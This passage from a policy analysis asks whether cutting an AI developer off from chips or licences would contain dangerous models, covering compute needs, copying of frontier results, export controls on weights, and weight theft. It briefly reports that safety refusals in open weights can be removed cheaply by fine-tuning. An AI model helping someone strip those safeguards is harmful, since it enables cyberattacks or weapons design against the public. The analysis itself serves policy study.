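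Peter Barnett, another of the researchers who reviewed plans for halting dangerous AI, reached a different result in 2025. He estimated how much compute it had taken to develop each of 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of them. But for the improvements that needed large amounts of compute, the amount needed roughly doubled each year. The count also gives every improvement equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few account for most of the gains.

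Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures for staff and computing at four laboratories to study whether more researchers could make up for scarce compute. Researchers were a good substitute in one version of their model but hardly any substitute in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Four laboratories are too few to settle which version is right.

The argument that research needs compute is weaker for a developer that copies than for one trying to discover something new. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. But in April 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, which scored the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic four and a half months earlier. Epoch AI suggests that if laboratories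 spend most of their research budgets finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

A developer under a cutoff would therefore probably keep improving as long as other laboratories published their methods, sold access to their models or released weights. If they stopped all three, the developer would have to run its own experiments on a shrinking share of the world's chips. The 2,000 H100s in the example could run many small experiments, but one large experiment would occupy them for months. A state with 100,000 H100s would be much less constrained.

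### Attempts to control the weights

The United States has tried to control models as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, and its threshold would now miss some very capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations, and training OpenAI's GPT-5 took two-thirds.

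The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China also set conditions on the transfer of model weights. A buyer that breaks them risks losing future chip licences, which gives Washington some leverage over models it could not otherwise control. That threat would not deter a buyer that has already been cut off. An inspector would also have trouble noticing a breach, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

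Export controls on model weights are most useful against the transfer of other people's models to the developer. They can keep a foreign laboratory from selling it a newer model and give that laboratory a reason to guard its files, but they can't stop theft. In 2024 RAND researchers described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and judged that defending them against the most capable states would take security measures that no laboratory then had. No export control would reach the developer's own weights, because they would never have to leave the country.

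### Which danger the revocation is meant to prevent

If the regime revoked the licence because of what the developer might build next, a cutoff could still delay or weaken the next model. The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the example's range of 13 months to four years is too wide to plan around. The developer would also benefit from whatever its rivals published in the meantime.

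A cutoff does much less if the existing model is the danger. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a computer network or design a weapon may need only one server. The developer's safeguards wouldn't prevent this, since anyone who holds the model's weights can remove the safeguards with further training. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one processor and less than $200.

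Cutting off one developer would also achieve little if equally dangerous models were free to download. Tom's Hardware reports that Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro tied for first place with xAI's Grok 4.7 in a set of cybersecurity tests by Artificial Analysis. Some leading closed models scored lower because they declined part of the work, so Xiaomi's model may not be the most skilled, but it would probably be among the most useful to an attacker.

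Some uses of an existing model do require many chips. A government that wanted to read every citizen's messages, or run a million agents against foreign networks at once, would need far more than one server, and each chip it lost would reduce how much it could do. A cutoff would also slow a developer that used its models to automate AI research. The agents might fit on a few thousand chips, but their experiments would need time on those same chips.

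Barnett and colleagues advise concentrating on inference where a dangerous model already exists. That advice would be hard to follow, because nothing available today can quickly stop chips that the developer owns. To stop a model that fits on eight chips, the regime would have to reach almost every suitable server in the country, including those that never belonged to the developer.
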